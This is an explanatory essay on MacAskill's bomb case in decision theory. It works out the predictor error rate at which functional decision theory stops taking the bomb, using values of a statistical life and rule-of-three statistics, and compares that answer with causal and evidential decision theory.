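# The bomb case in decision theory: the predictor's error rate and doubts about the setup

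## What is the bomb case, and what do the main decision theories say about it?

The bomb case is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. The philosopher William MacAskill devised it for *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an essay on the forum LessWrong. An agent must choose between two boxes and can see a live bomb in one of them. A predictor who almost never errs about the agent's choice put the bomb there. The agent can pay $100 to take the other box safely. Functional decision theory (FDT) says the agent should take the box with the bomb, because the predictor would almost never have put a bomb there for an agent that takes that box. MacAskill considers this one of several problems that are fatal to FDT as it stands. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that taking the box with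 the bomb is the right decision.

### Newcomb's problem and three theories

The bomb case derives from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which an agent stands before a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor has already left, and the agent must choose whether to take both boxes or only the closed one. Nothing can now change the contents, so taking both always brings $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. Yet most people who take only the closed box leave with $1,000,000, while most who take both leave with $1,000.

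Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that it would be best to learn it had done. Write V for the value of the outcome, x for what the agent has observed, a for an act and E for the expected value. EDT picks the act that maximises

E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a),

which is an ordinary conditional expectation. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is very good evidence that the box is full. One-boxing comes out at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so EDT recommends one box.

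Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. Its formula is

E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that we set the act by hand, let the change affect whatever the act causes, and leave everything else alone. The predictor has already done its work, so the closed box has the same probability p of being full whichever act the agent considers. The expected payoff of two-boxing is therefore exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever p is.

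FDT, the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, moves the point of intervention. The agent thinks of its choice as the output of a function, one that may be running in more places than its own head, and asks which output would be best. In slightly shortened notation it maximises

E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)).

When an FDT agent imagines giving a different output, it also imagines changes in whatever is linked to that output by what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two processes are linked in this way when they compute the same function, so that if one gave a different output, the other would too. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence,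 and repainting one would leave the other pink. A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator. When an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it therefore also imagines that she foresaw this, so it gets the same figures as EDT and reaches the same answer.

FDT doesn't agree with EDT about every correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent following EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An agent following CDT or FDT smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's choice.

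Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a general method for working out what depends on what in this sense, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. MacAskill criticizes FDT on this point elsewhere in the essay, but in the bomb case he grants the dependence that FDT requires.

### What FDT does with an observation

EDT and CDT both condition on the observation. Their formulas include OBS = x, so the agent rules out every possibility that conflicts with what it sees. FDT does not condition on the observation. It uses x only as the function's input, so the agent is setting the function's output on x. Yudkowsky and Soares say this explicitly, and it matters a great deal in the bomb case.

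The paper's own illustration is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave the $1,000 behind. If the agent sees two full boxes, then on CDT and EDT it should take both, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. On FDT it should leave the $1,000, because an agent whose decision procedure outputs "take one box" on seeing two full boxes can expect about $990,000. If the output is "take both", the predictor will probably have left out the million, and the agent can expect only about $11,000. One displayed line in the paper adds OBS = full to the FDT formula, but that looks like a slip. It contradicts the general definition, and the sum that follows it includes a 1% chance that the box is empty, which conditioning on a full box would rule out.

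Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, describes the same feature less sympathetically in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz writes that the agent can see the million, but that on FDT this is irrelevant, and what matters is what would be in the box on different assumptions about what FDT recommends. Schwarz calls the resulting advice insane but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

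### The bomb

In MacAskill's case, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent that takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast the agent's choice by running a simulation of the agent. She put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and left it empty if she forecast Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, or 10^-24. She left a note explaining that she forecast Right and so put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. It has a happy life, and it knows that it will never meet anyone again or face another predicted choice.

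The case specifies that you are alone and will have no later encounters, so that a defender of FDT cannot argue that taking Left builds a useful reputation or helps you when you next meet a predictor.

CDT recommends Right. The bomb is already in Left and nothing the agent does now can remove it, so choosing Left means death and choosing Right means losing $100. EDT also recommends Right, even though it recommends one-boxing in the original Newcomb problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see into the opaque box, so the choice is evidence about what it contains. In the bomb case, the agent already knows the bomb is in Left. Given that knowledge, choosing Left is evidence that the predictor made a mistake, not that the box is empty.

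Under FDT, the agent uses the sight of the bomb only to identify which output it is setting, the one for the input "there is a bomb in Left". It does not treat the bomb as a fixed fact when it compares outcomes. If the output is Left, the predictor's simulation ran the same function and also chose Left, so the predictor put no bomb there and the agent keeps its $100. If the output is Right, the simulation chose Right, so the predictor put a bomb in Left and the agent pays $100. The agent therefore compares an almost certain loss of $100 with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, and it takes Left unless death is bad enough to outweigh a chance that small.

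MacAskill's objection relies on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should take the act that yields the most. An agent that sees the bomb and is sure of the consequences can save its life for $100, so taking Left violates the principle.

Leaving $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem violates it too, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted that in print. But the bomb case differs in more than its stakes. An FDT agent in the transparent Newcomb problem usually sees the full box and leaves rich, whereas in the bomb case it sees the bomb only when the predictor has made a mistake.

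### What did the simulation see?

Readers commenting on MacAskill's essay found a gap in the case as he wrote it. The predictor watched a simulation choose, but MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb.

Wei Dai, whose earlier work Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of FDT, considered both possibilities. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, it took Left, which was free and safe. The predictor therefore forecast Left, and a bomb in the box can only result from her rare error. Dai argued that the agent should then take Right, and an FDT-style theory agrees. The forecast depended on the function's output for an *empty* box, while the agent is now setting the output for a box with a bomb, so its choice doesn't affect the forecast. There is some small chance of a bomb either way. If there is one, Left kills the agent and Right costs $100, so Right is better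 however small that chance is. FDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. Stuart Armstrong, who called the example "a bit underdefined", drew a similar distinction. He held that the agent should take Left if the predictor simulated its response to reading that she had forecast Right, and should take Right if she didn't simulate that response and the agent simply knows her forecast.

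The note is also hard to reconcile with the predictor's stated error rate. One commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) considered an agent that reads the note and does the opposite of the prediction in it. A predictor who always leaves a truthful note will be wrong about this agent every time, so she can't also have a failure rate of 10^-24 for every agent she might meet. The same commenter argued that FDT recommends Right under almost any rule for when such notes appear. So MacAskill's claim about FDT doesn't follow from his wording alone.

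The setup is easy to repair, though, and the objection still applies afterwards. A 2026 restatement called Bomb* stipulates that the predictor forecast what the agent would do *on seeing a bomb in Left*, and that her failure rate applies to that forecast. The agent can see into the box, so the note is unnecessary. This also solves the problem of the contrary agent, because the forecast now concerns a single input and always has a consistent answer. An agent that would take Left on seeing a bomb finds an empty box, unless the predictor errs. The restatement also replaces the $100 with an afternoon of cleaning up glitter, but the repair doesn't depend on that change.

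The simulation can also be removed without changing what FDT recommends. If the predictor had worked out the agent's choice by studying its brain, without simulating anyone, the forecast would still depend on the same function and FDT would still recommend Left. So FDT doesn't need the defense of Left given in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, which is that the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one, and so doesn't really choose Left knowing that it will burn. From here on, "the bomb case" means this repaired version.

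### Policies, error rates and the price of death

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might see. Here the agent might see a bomb in Left or an empty Left, and it can take Left or Right in either case, so there are four policies. The two that take Right when Left is empty can be dropped, since nobody thinks an agent should pay $100 to avoid an empty box. The other two differ only in what the agent does if it sees a bomb. A Left-taker is an agent that would take Left, and a Right-taker is one that would take Right. These labels apply even if the agent never sees a bomb, and most Left-takers never will.

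| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Left-taker | Finds Left empty, takes it, loses nothing | Finds a bomb in Left, takes it, burns to death |
| Right-taker | Finds a bomb in Left, pays $100 for Right | Finds Left empty, takes it, loses nothing |

The error rate, ε, is the probability that the predictor is wrong about an agent. MacAskill gives a single figure, 10^-24, but the table shows two kinds of error, and a predictor could be more accurate about Left-takers than about Right-takers, or the reverse. Where that matters, the two groups need separate rates. The cost of death, D, is how bad burning to death is for the agent, expressed in dollars so that it can be compared with the $100.

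Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, pointed out under the published essay that the argument for Left doesn't depend on exotic reasoning about mathematical functions once the case is in this form. It is a one-player game with an element of chance, and Left is the better strategy by the odds before play begins. Judging a policy without updating means scoring it by those earlier odds. CDT and EDT instead score the act by the odds after the agent has looked in the box.

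The case for FDT's recommendation therefore depends on the error rate ε. If the predictor tosses a coin, ε is one half and half of all Left-takers burn to death to save $100, so an FDT agent that valued its life would take Right. The recommendation switches to Left at some error rate between one half and 10^-24, and that threshold depends on D. A second question is whether the agent should believe the description it has been given. If a Left-taker sees a bomb, either the predictor has made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error or part of the description is false. Soares, for one, has rejected the premise altogether. This leaves open whether an agent that doubts the description should still take Left.

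## At what error rate does functional decision theory stop taking the bomb?

FDT stops recommending Left when the risk of burning to death outweighs saving $100. The error rate at which this happens depends on how much agents who take Left and agents who take Right would each expect to lose before looking in the boxes.

### Deriving the threshold

A Left-taker loses D if the predictor errs and nothing if she is right, so its expected cost is εD.

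A Right-taker loses $100 if the predictor is right and nothing if she errs, so its expected cost is (1 − ε) × 100.

FDT recommends Left when εD is smaller than (1 − ε) × 100. The two costs are equal when

ε = 100 / (D + 100).

Suppose the agent's death counts as a $1 million loss. FDT then recommends Left if the predictor's error rate is below 1 in 10,001, and Right if it is above that. If the predictor errs once in 1,000 times, a Left-taker expects to lose $1,000 and a Right-taker $99.90, so FDT recommends Right. If she errs once in 100,000 times, a Left-taker expects to lose $10 and a Right-taker almost $100, so FDT recommends Left.

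As in the repaired case, ε is the predictor's error rate in forecasting what the agent does on seeing a bomb in Left. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy rather than a single output. The threshold is the same for both versions, because the predictor considers only the agent's response to a bomb, and under either version the agent takes Left when it is empty.

The condition for taking Left can also be written as ε / (1 − ε) < 100 / D, which means that the odds of an error must be smaller than the ratio of the $100 to the loss from dying. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* arrived at the same ratio for an agent that can't see into the box and has only a note saying Left is safe. That agent should believe the note only if the chance that it is false is no greater than the ratio. The ratio is the largest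 risk of death worth taking to save $100, whatever the source of the risk.

The table gives the threshold for several values of D. One is $14.2 million, which the US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses when it weighs safety measures against their cost. It is the current figure in DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for analyses with a base year of 2025.

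| Cost of death (D) | FDT takes Left if the predictor errs less often than |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 2 |
| $9,900 | 1 in 100 |
| $1 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 million | about 1 in 100,000 |
| $14.2 million (official US figure) | about 1 in 142,000 |
| $1 billion | about 1 in 10 million |
| about $10^26 | 1 in a trillion trillion |
| Infinite | no rate above zero is low enough |

At MacAskill's stated error rate of 10^-24, FDT recommends Left unless death is worse for the agent than losing about $10^26. If the predictor were right only 99% of the time, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, FDT would recommend Left only to an agent that puts the cost of its own death below $9,900.

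### When the predictor is better at forecasting one kind of agent

The derivation assumed that the predictor errs equally often about everyone. Write ε_L for her error rate about Left-takers and ε_R for her error rate about Right-takers. A Left-taker's expected cost is then ε_L × D, a Right-taker's is (1 − ε_R) × 100, and they are equal when

ε_L = 100 × (1 − ε_R) / D.

With D at $1 million, the threshold for ε_L is 1 in 10,000 if the predictor is never wrong about Right-takers. It falls to 1 in 20,000 if she is wrong about half of them, and to 1 in 100,000, only a tenfold drop, if she is wrong about nine in ten.

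The error rate for Left-takers, ε_L, matters far more than the rate for Right-takers, ε_R, because the sums at stake are so unequal. Changing ε_R can move a Right-taker's expected cost only between zero and $100, while changing ε_L can move a Left-taker's between zero and D. A predictor who forecasts Right for everybody is never wrong about Right-takers and always wrong about Left-takers. If nearly all the agents she meets are Right-takers, her overall error rate will be very low, even though she will have killed every Left-taker she met. So the 10^-24 figure supports taking Left only if it is her error rate for Left-takers, and whether any such figure could apply to the agent in front of the boxes is a separate question.

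### What should the cost of death be?

DOT's $14.2 million is what economists call the value of a statistical life. Other official figures are similar. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, start from the US Department of Health and Human Services' figure for 2024, about $13.4 million, which would put the threshold at 1 in 134,000. They estimate a world average of 3.76 million international dollars (dollars adjusted for what they buy in each country), which would put it near 1 in 38,000. Because they scale the value with income, a poor agent in the bomb case, to whom $100 matters more, should accept a higher error rate than a rich one.

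The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains where such figures come from in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, using an example with the same stakes as the bomb case. Each of 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. A typical member of this group is indifferent between losing $100 and running a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, which is the table's threshold for D = $10 million.

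The EPA warns that the result doesn't tell us what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. An agent that can see the bomb faces certain death if it takes Left, so an official figure could badly understate what its life is worth to it. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff illustrates the problem with Russian roulette in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* Someone might play for £1 if only one of the gun's two million barrels was loaded. If one of two barrels was loaded, the risk would be a million times greater, but it would be odd to call that person irrational for refusing to play for £1 million. Wolff assumes that many people would not take a 50% risk of death for any amount of money.

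That refusal is compatible with a finite D. The agent can't use the money if they die, and even if they live, a second million adds less than the first, so perhaps no sum could make up for a 50% chance of dying. D is better understood as a comparison between two harms. If death is 100,000 times as bad as losing $100, then D is $10 million, even though the agent would never agree to die for $10 million.

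FDT compares policies before the agent has looked, when a policy of taking Left means running a small risk of death to save $100. Official values describe this kind of choice, but not the choice of an agent that has seen the bomb and takes its presence as given. CDT and EDT hardly need a figure for that agent, since they recommend Right as long as death is worse than losing $100.

Even for the small risk, $14.2 million may be too low. The official values cover deaths in general, and this one is slow and by fire. EPA reports that people pay more to avoid a risk of cancer than other risks of death, perhaps partly out of dread, and people surely dread burning too. If burning were ten times as bad as an ordinary fatal accident, D would be $142 million and the threshold about 1 in 1.4 million. D may also be higher because a Left-taker accepts a risk to keep $100, while EPA's respondents pay to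 remove one. Wolff notes that people tend to ask for more to part with something than they would have paid to get it.

Other adjustments go the opposite way. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, which weighs the costs and benefits of COVID-19 measures, allows for each further reduction in risk being worth less when the reductions are large. One reason to expect this is that people buying safety eventually run out of money. Wolff discusses the legal scholar Richard Posner's suggestion that people may spend disproportionately little on very improbable catastrophes. An agent with that attitude would be even more willing to take Left at 10^-24.

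MacAskill's agent is the last person in the universe and has nowhere to spend $100. Unless the fine stands for some real loss to the agent, no finite D makes sense.

All this makes the threshold uncertain by a factor of ten or more. That would matter a great deal if the predictor erred once in 100,000 times, but it makes no difference at MacAskill's rate of 10^-24. At that rate, FDT would recommend Right only if D were about seven million trillion times DOT's figure, and the dread of fire can't plausibly account for that.

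### What if death is infinitely bad?

An agent might hold that no amount of money compares with its life. D is then infinite, so εD is infinite and FDT recommends Right for every ε above zero. In an online exchange about the case, a critic of Left asked why anyone facing the bomb should put a finite value on their life. Heighn, who wrote *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, accepted that FDT recommends Right on this assumption but pointed out that any act carries some chance of death. If death is infinitely bad, every act has an infinite expected cost, and the agent can no longer choose by comparing expected costs.

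Yudkowsky and Soares rule out an infinite D, since they require a utility function for which expected values are always finite. A defender of infinite D could drop that requirement and have the agent minimize its probability of death, considering money only when two acts are equally dangerous. Such an agent can at least make choices, and it takes Right. But it would also pay everything it owned to lower its risk of death by one in a trillion trillion.

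Ordinary life would be very hard for such an agent. When Wolff was writing, about 3,500 people died on Britain's roads each year, roughly 1 in 17,000 people. The agent could never cross a road to collect $100, or even $1 million, if staying at home were even slightly safer.

Most people accept small risks for modest rewards, which limits the D they can claim. Someone who would knowingly run a 1-in-100-million risk of death for $100 has a D of at most about $10 billion, so FDT's threshold for them is at least about 1 in 100 million. They may have other objections to taking Left at an error rate of 10^-24, but they can't object that their life has infinite value.

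### Other published calculations

In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn reaches the same figure as the table does for MacAskill's stated error rate. Heighn writes that Left is correct unless the agent values its life at more than $100 trillion trillion ($10^26).

In the online exchange, Heighn valued a life at $1 million, which makes the expected cost of Left 10^-24 × $1,000,000, or $10^-18. Heighn compared this with the critic's proposed strategy of taking Left unless it contains a bomb. In MacAskill's original wording, the predictor forecasts the choice itself. An agent with the critic's strategy takes Right if she puts in a bomb and Left if she doesn't, so she can do either without being wrong. The agent's expected cost is p × $100, where p is the chance that she puts in a bomb, which for Heighn depends on how "mean" she is. Always taking Left has the lower expected cost whenever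 p is above 10^-20, so the critic's strategy does better only if she is almost certain not to put in a bomb. In the formula with separate error rates, p replaces (1 − ε_R).

Another commenter on the case also assumed a life worth $1 million but put the point of indifference near an error rate of 1 in 100,000, whereas the table has 1 in 10,000. The commenter reasoned that an agent looking at the bomb might be the predictor's simulation rather than the real agent. If it is the simulation, choosing Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100. The commenter put the chance that the predictor would simulate this particular scene somewhere between 10% and 100%, and used 10% in the calculation. With an error rate of 1 in Y, the two sides balance when

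(1/10) × $100 = (1/Y) × $1,000,000,

which gives Y = 100,000. Without the one-in-ten chance, the left-hand side would be $100 instead of $10, and Y would be 10,000, as in the table.

The one-in-ten discount doesn't apply to the repaired bomb case. The predictor always bases her decision on what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, so a Right-taker pays the $100 whenever she predicts this correctly, which is nearly always. The discount would apply if the predictor left the box empty for nine out of ten Right-takers, which is the case of ε_R = 0.9 above and gives the same 1 in 100,000.

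The commenter also kept the error rate at 10^-24 and found that, with the same discount, the risk would stop being worthwhile once the fine fell to $10^-17. But their intuition was that they would probably not risk anything serious for less than about a tenth of a cent, though they thought they might start to care about such sums if they expected to play trillions of times. They readily accepted that there was a tipping point, and said that an error rate of 1 in 10 would certainly change their choice.

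### Why a poor predictor is good enough in Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem also has a threshold, but a much lower one. *The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem* calculates that taking one box has the higher expected value once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In the bomb case, with D at $10 million, the predictor has to be accurate about 99.999% of the time for functional decision theory to take the bomb.

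Both figures follow from one rule. A policy is better than its rival if the predictor's error rate is below G / (G + L), where G is how much better the policy does when she is right and L is how much worse it does when she is wrong.

In Newcomb's problem, a correct prediction gives a one-boxer $1,000,000 and a two-boxer $1,000, so G is $999,000. A wrong prediction gives a one-boxer nothing and a two-boxer $1,001,000, so L is $1,001,000. Because G and L are nearly equal, the threshold error rate is close to 50%. It is 999,000 / 2,000,000, or 49.95% (an accuracy of 50.05%).

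In the bomb case, a Left-taker does better than a Right-taker by only $100 when the predictor is right, and worse by D when she is wrong. Putting G = 100 and L = D into the rule gives 100 / (100 + D) again.

The difference comes from the ratio of the stakes, not from the bomb or the open boxes. Newcomb's problem would require just as accurate a predictor if the large prize were small enough. Suppose the closed box may hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000, and the other box still holds $1,000. One-boxers then get $1 more than two-boxers when the predictor is right and $2,001 less when she is wrong, so the threshold error rate drops to 1 in 2,002. In the bomb case, the predictor can be much less accurate if Right is expensive enough. If taking Right costs $1 million and death counts as a $10 million loss, FDT recommends Left whenever the predictor errs less than once in 11 times.

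### Why the error rate doesn't matter to CDT and EDT

CDT and EDT have no threshold in the bomb case. On both theories, once the agent sees the bomb, Left costs D and Right costs $100, whatever the value of ε.

EDT and CDT take the bomb's presence as given, however unlikely it was beforehand. A lower error rate makes it more surprising for a Left-taker to see a bomb, but it doesn't make the bomb less deadly, so both theories would recommend Right just as firmly if the predictor erred once in 10^1000 times.

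If the predictor *cannot* err, it is impossible to see a bomb and take Left, so EDT cannot evaluate Left by conditioning on it. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of EDT excludes acts with a probability of zero, which makes Right the only option. CDT can still evaluate Left, because it holds the bomb's location fixed under the supposition that the agent takes Left.

The error rate does matter to both theories if the agent has to choose earlier. If the boxes are closed, EDT treats taking Left as evidence that the predictor forecast Left, puts the chance of a bomb at ε, and takes Left if ε is below 100 / D. (This threshold is very slightly higher than FDT's because an agent that can't see an empty Left pays $100 every time it takes Right.) The error rate matters to CDT if the agent can bind itself to a policy before the predictor studies it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an agent would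 gladly bind itself to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since this would cause the predictor to fill the box. By the same reasoning, it would bind itself to Left in the bomb case whenever ε was below 100 / (D + 100). All three theories can therefore give roughly the same threshold, but they differ on whether it still affects the choice once the agent can see the bomb.

### Is it a problem that the advice flips so sharply?

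If D is $1 million, an agent following FDT risks death when the predictor's error rate is 1 in 11,000 but pays to avoid that risk when the rate is 1 in 9,000. It can seem strange that such a small difference decides whether an agent takes a box with a bomb in it.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has a section on implausible discontinuities, though it concerns a different kind of switch. MacAskill imagines a physical process that influences both an agent's choice and the contents of the boxes in Newcomb's problem, and gradually makes this process more like a predictor. He argues that at some point a tiny physical change will make FDT switch from taking two boxes to taking one.

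Demski replied that any theory based on expected utility has flips like this. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, the theory recommends the second, and a very small change in the situation can reverse that. For example, if a coin determines which of two causal structures an agent is in, slightly adjusting the coin can change what CDT recommends.

This reply is convincing when applied to the error rate. Although the advice switches abruptly at the threshold, the expected costs change gradually. At 1 in 11,000, a Left-taker expects to lose $90.91 and a Right-taker $99.99, a difference of about $9. At 1 in 9,000, the Left-taker expects to lose $111.11, and Right is better by about $11. The difference shrinks to zero as the error rate approaches the threshold, so an agent that gets the advice wrong there expects to lose very little, judged before it looks in the boxes.

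The reply answers MacAskill's own example less completely. If a process either counts as computing the agent's function or doesn't, the expected values could themselves jump when a small change makes it count. Whether they do depends on whether subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, and Demski's comments on another part of the draft suggest that it can. Suppose a predictor judges people by their nationality, and the agent shares its reason for two-boxing with 10% of its compatriots. If the agent's procedure gave a different output, that 10% might choose differently too, which would shift the predictor's evidence a little without necessarily changing her forecast. But FDT still lacks a general account of this dependence.

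Far from the threshold, wrongly taking Left is a much worse mistake than wrongly taking Right. An agent that takes Right when the error rate is tiny gives up at most $100. An agent that takes Left because it believes the rate is tiny, when it is actually 1 in 100, has an expected loss of $10,000 instead of $99, even if its life is worth only $1 million.

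## What would an error rate of one in a trillion trillion mean?

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives the predictor a failure rate of 1 in a trillion trillion but does not specify which predictions the rate covers or how the agent came to know it. Both details matter because an agent that takes Left stakes its life on that rate.

### Three readings of the rate

A commenter called JBlack at first argued for Left in the discussion under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, on the assumption that the rate held in every scenario. JBlack then reread the case, withdrew the argument and listed three things the figure could be:

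- A measured frequency. Someone has tested the predictor an immense number of times, and 10^-24 is the accepted estimate of how often she errs in cases drawn at random from that sample.
- A population rate. In theory she errs once in 10^24 predictions over some assumed mix of agents, which may or may not include any that decide the way this one does.
- A universal bound. Her chance of error is at most 10^-24 for every agent in every situation.

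JBlack thought the universal bound was impossible and the other two were too weak to support Left, and so concluded that FDT recommends Right.

FDT's advice depends on the predictor's chance of being wrong about this particular agent, so an average error rate is not enough. A measured frequency or a population rate mostly reflects her accuracy with other people. Said Achmiz, who argued for Right in the same discussion, read the figure as a track record of a trillion trillion predictions with one mistake. Soares replied that this was still vague, because it described "an unspecified history against unspecified players".

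JBlack's conclusion goes too far, though, because the average error rate does limit the rate for Left-takers. Let s be the share of Left-takers among the agents that the figure covers. Even if all of the predictor's errors were about Left-takers, her error rate for them would be at most 10^-24 / s. If one agent in a billion was a Left-taker, that limit would be 10^-15. An agent that values its life at $10 million takes Left if the error rate is below about 1 in 100,000, which is ten billion times higher than that limit. The error rate for Left-takers could exceed 1 in 100,000 only if fewer than about 1 in 10^19 agents were Left-takers.

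So either kind of average would be enough if the agent also knew that Left-takers made up even a tiny part of the sample. MacAskill doesn't say that they did. Several people in the discussion say that they would take Left, but they might not do so if they faced a real bomb. The agent may also differ from other Left-takers in some way that makes it harder to predict. For example, it is the last person in the universe, and presumably most of the people in the sample were not.

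In comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski wrote that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, which Demski called the problem's "construction". If MacAskill had described one, it would show which agents face the boxes and how often the predictor is wrong about each kind.

### Which predictions can come true?

JBlack argued against the universal bound on the grounds that no predictor could ever be right about a "self-harming agent". Whether that is true depends on what the agent does in each of the two situations it might face. The table lists the four possible policies and their results under MacAskill's original wording, in which the predictor forecasts Left or Right.

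| Policy | On seeing a bomb | On seeing an empty Left | Does a forecast of "Left" come true? | Does a forecast of "Right" come true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | Left | Left | Yes | No |
| Always Right | Right | Right | No | Yes |
| ObeyBot | Right | Left | Yes | Yes |
| SpiteBot | Left | Right | No | No |

The names ObeyBot and SpiteBot come from another commenter in the discussion. ObeyBot cares only about making the predictor right and doesn't mind whether it burns to death or loses $100. SpiteBot always does the opposite of what the predictor forecast.

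ObeyBot's behavior here is ordinary, even though the agent sounds strange. It takes Left if Left is empty and pays the $100 if there is a bomb, as would most people and an agent following CDT or EDT. The Right-takers in the earlier calculations follow the same policy, which Achmiz defended.

This makes a track record hard to interpret. Against agents like these, a predictor can choose each forecast by tossing a coin and be right every time. The commenter argued that a trillion trillion successes against a population almost entirely of ObeyBots would not show whether the predictor had any skill. Achmiz had raised a similar doubt about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If everyone who sees a million dollars takes one box and everyone else takes two, an observer can't tell whether a perfect predictor filled the boxes or people are just responding to what they see.

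JBlack's claim is correct about SpiteBot, the contrary agent described earlier. If SpiteBot can see the forecast, no predictor can correctly predict its choice.

But the claim is false of an agent that always takes Left, because the predictor can be right about it every time by forecasting Left. Such an agent would harm itself if it saw a bomb, which is presumably why JBlack counted it as self-harming, but it never sees one if the forecast is correct. FDT recommends this policy, not SpiteBot's. FDT's recommendation therefore depends on a low error rate only for agents that always take Left, which is logically possible in this case.

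Another participant suggested that the predictor could keep the bound for everyone by sometimes closing the boxes and leaving no note. SpiteBot can't react against contents it can't see, so she can then predict it like anyone else. A SpiteBot could still see a bomb in an open box, but only extremely rarely.

### When both predictions would come true

ObeyBot leaves the predictor free to put in a bomb or not, so Heighn's estimate of how much this policy loses depended on how "mean" the predictor was. Under MacAskill's original wording, FDT's advice therefore depends on how she makes that choice.

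Suppose the predictor is kind and leaves the box empty whenever a forecast of Left would come true. An ObeyBot then almost never pays anything. If she makes a mistake and it sees a bomb, it pays $100 and lives, whereas an agent that always takes Left would die. FDT therefore recommends Right on seeing a bomb. If she instead puts in a bomb whenever a forecast of Right would come true, FDT recommends Left, as in the earlier calculations. JBlack distinguished a "helpful" predictor from an "adversarial" one along these lines. Soares made the same point, saying that an agent that takes Right only if there is a bomb has a reason to switch to Left only if the predictor is "trigger-happy".

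Some predictors would have a motive to attack too readily. A 2026 proposal for a "pragmatic" version of FDT compares the bomb case to a ransomware attack, in which a criminal encrypts a company's data and demands $100 to restore it. The attack leaves the criminal worse off if the company refuses to pay, so the criminal tries to predict the response first. A company that pays only when someone locks its data is an ObeyBot. The criminal could correctly predict that an ObeyBot won't pay and leave it alone, or correctly predict that it will pay and attack it, but would make money only by attacking.

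The repaired bomb case removes this freedom, because the forecast concerns only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. Each policy now has exactly one true forecast, which is Left for SpiteBot and agents that always take Left, and Right for ObeyBot and agents that always take Right. A universal bound is therefore consistent, even with SpiteBot included.

The Bomb* version in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* puts the predictor's failure rate at one in a trillion trillion "in this situation". Specifying the situation helps, but the rate has to be the chance of error before anyone looks in the box. A Left-taker that already sees a bomb knows that the predictor forecast Right and that it will take Left itself, so for that agent the chance of error is 100%.

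MacAskill or anyone else can stipulate that the error rate is a bound for this agent in this situation, and FDT's recommendation then follows. Soares was willing to assume an accurate predictor "by fiat". But the agent in the story is supposed to *know* the rate, which raises the question of how it could have learned it.

### How many trials would it take?

Suppose the predictor has made no mistakes in n trials. If her true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n.

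To show with 95% confidence that her error rate is at most 10^-24, the predictor would need about 3 × 10^24 trials without an error. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^23 microseconds, so she would have had to make about seven predictions every microsecond since the Big Bang. Roughly 117 billion people have ever lived, and each would have had to face the boxes about 26 trillion times. On Achmiz's reading, she has made one error in 10^24 predictions, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7 × 10^-24.

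MacAskill's error rate of one in a trillion trillion makes the odds look overwhelming, but for any ordinary value of life, FDT would recommend the same choice at a far higher rate. If the agent values its life at $10 million, it is enough to know that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000, and 300,000 trials without an error would show that with 95% confidence. If the agent values its life at $1 billion, it needs about 30 million error-free trials, which is a large experiment but not an absurd one.

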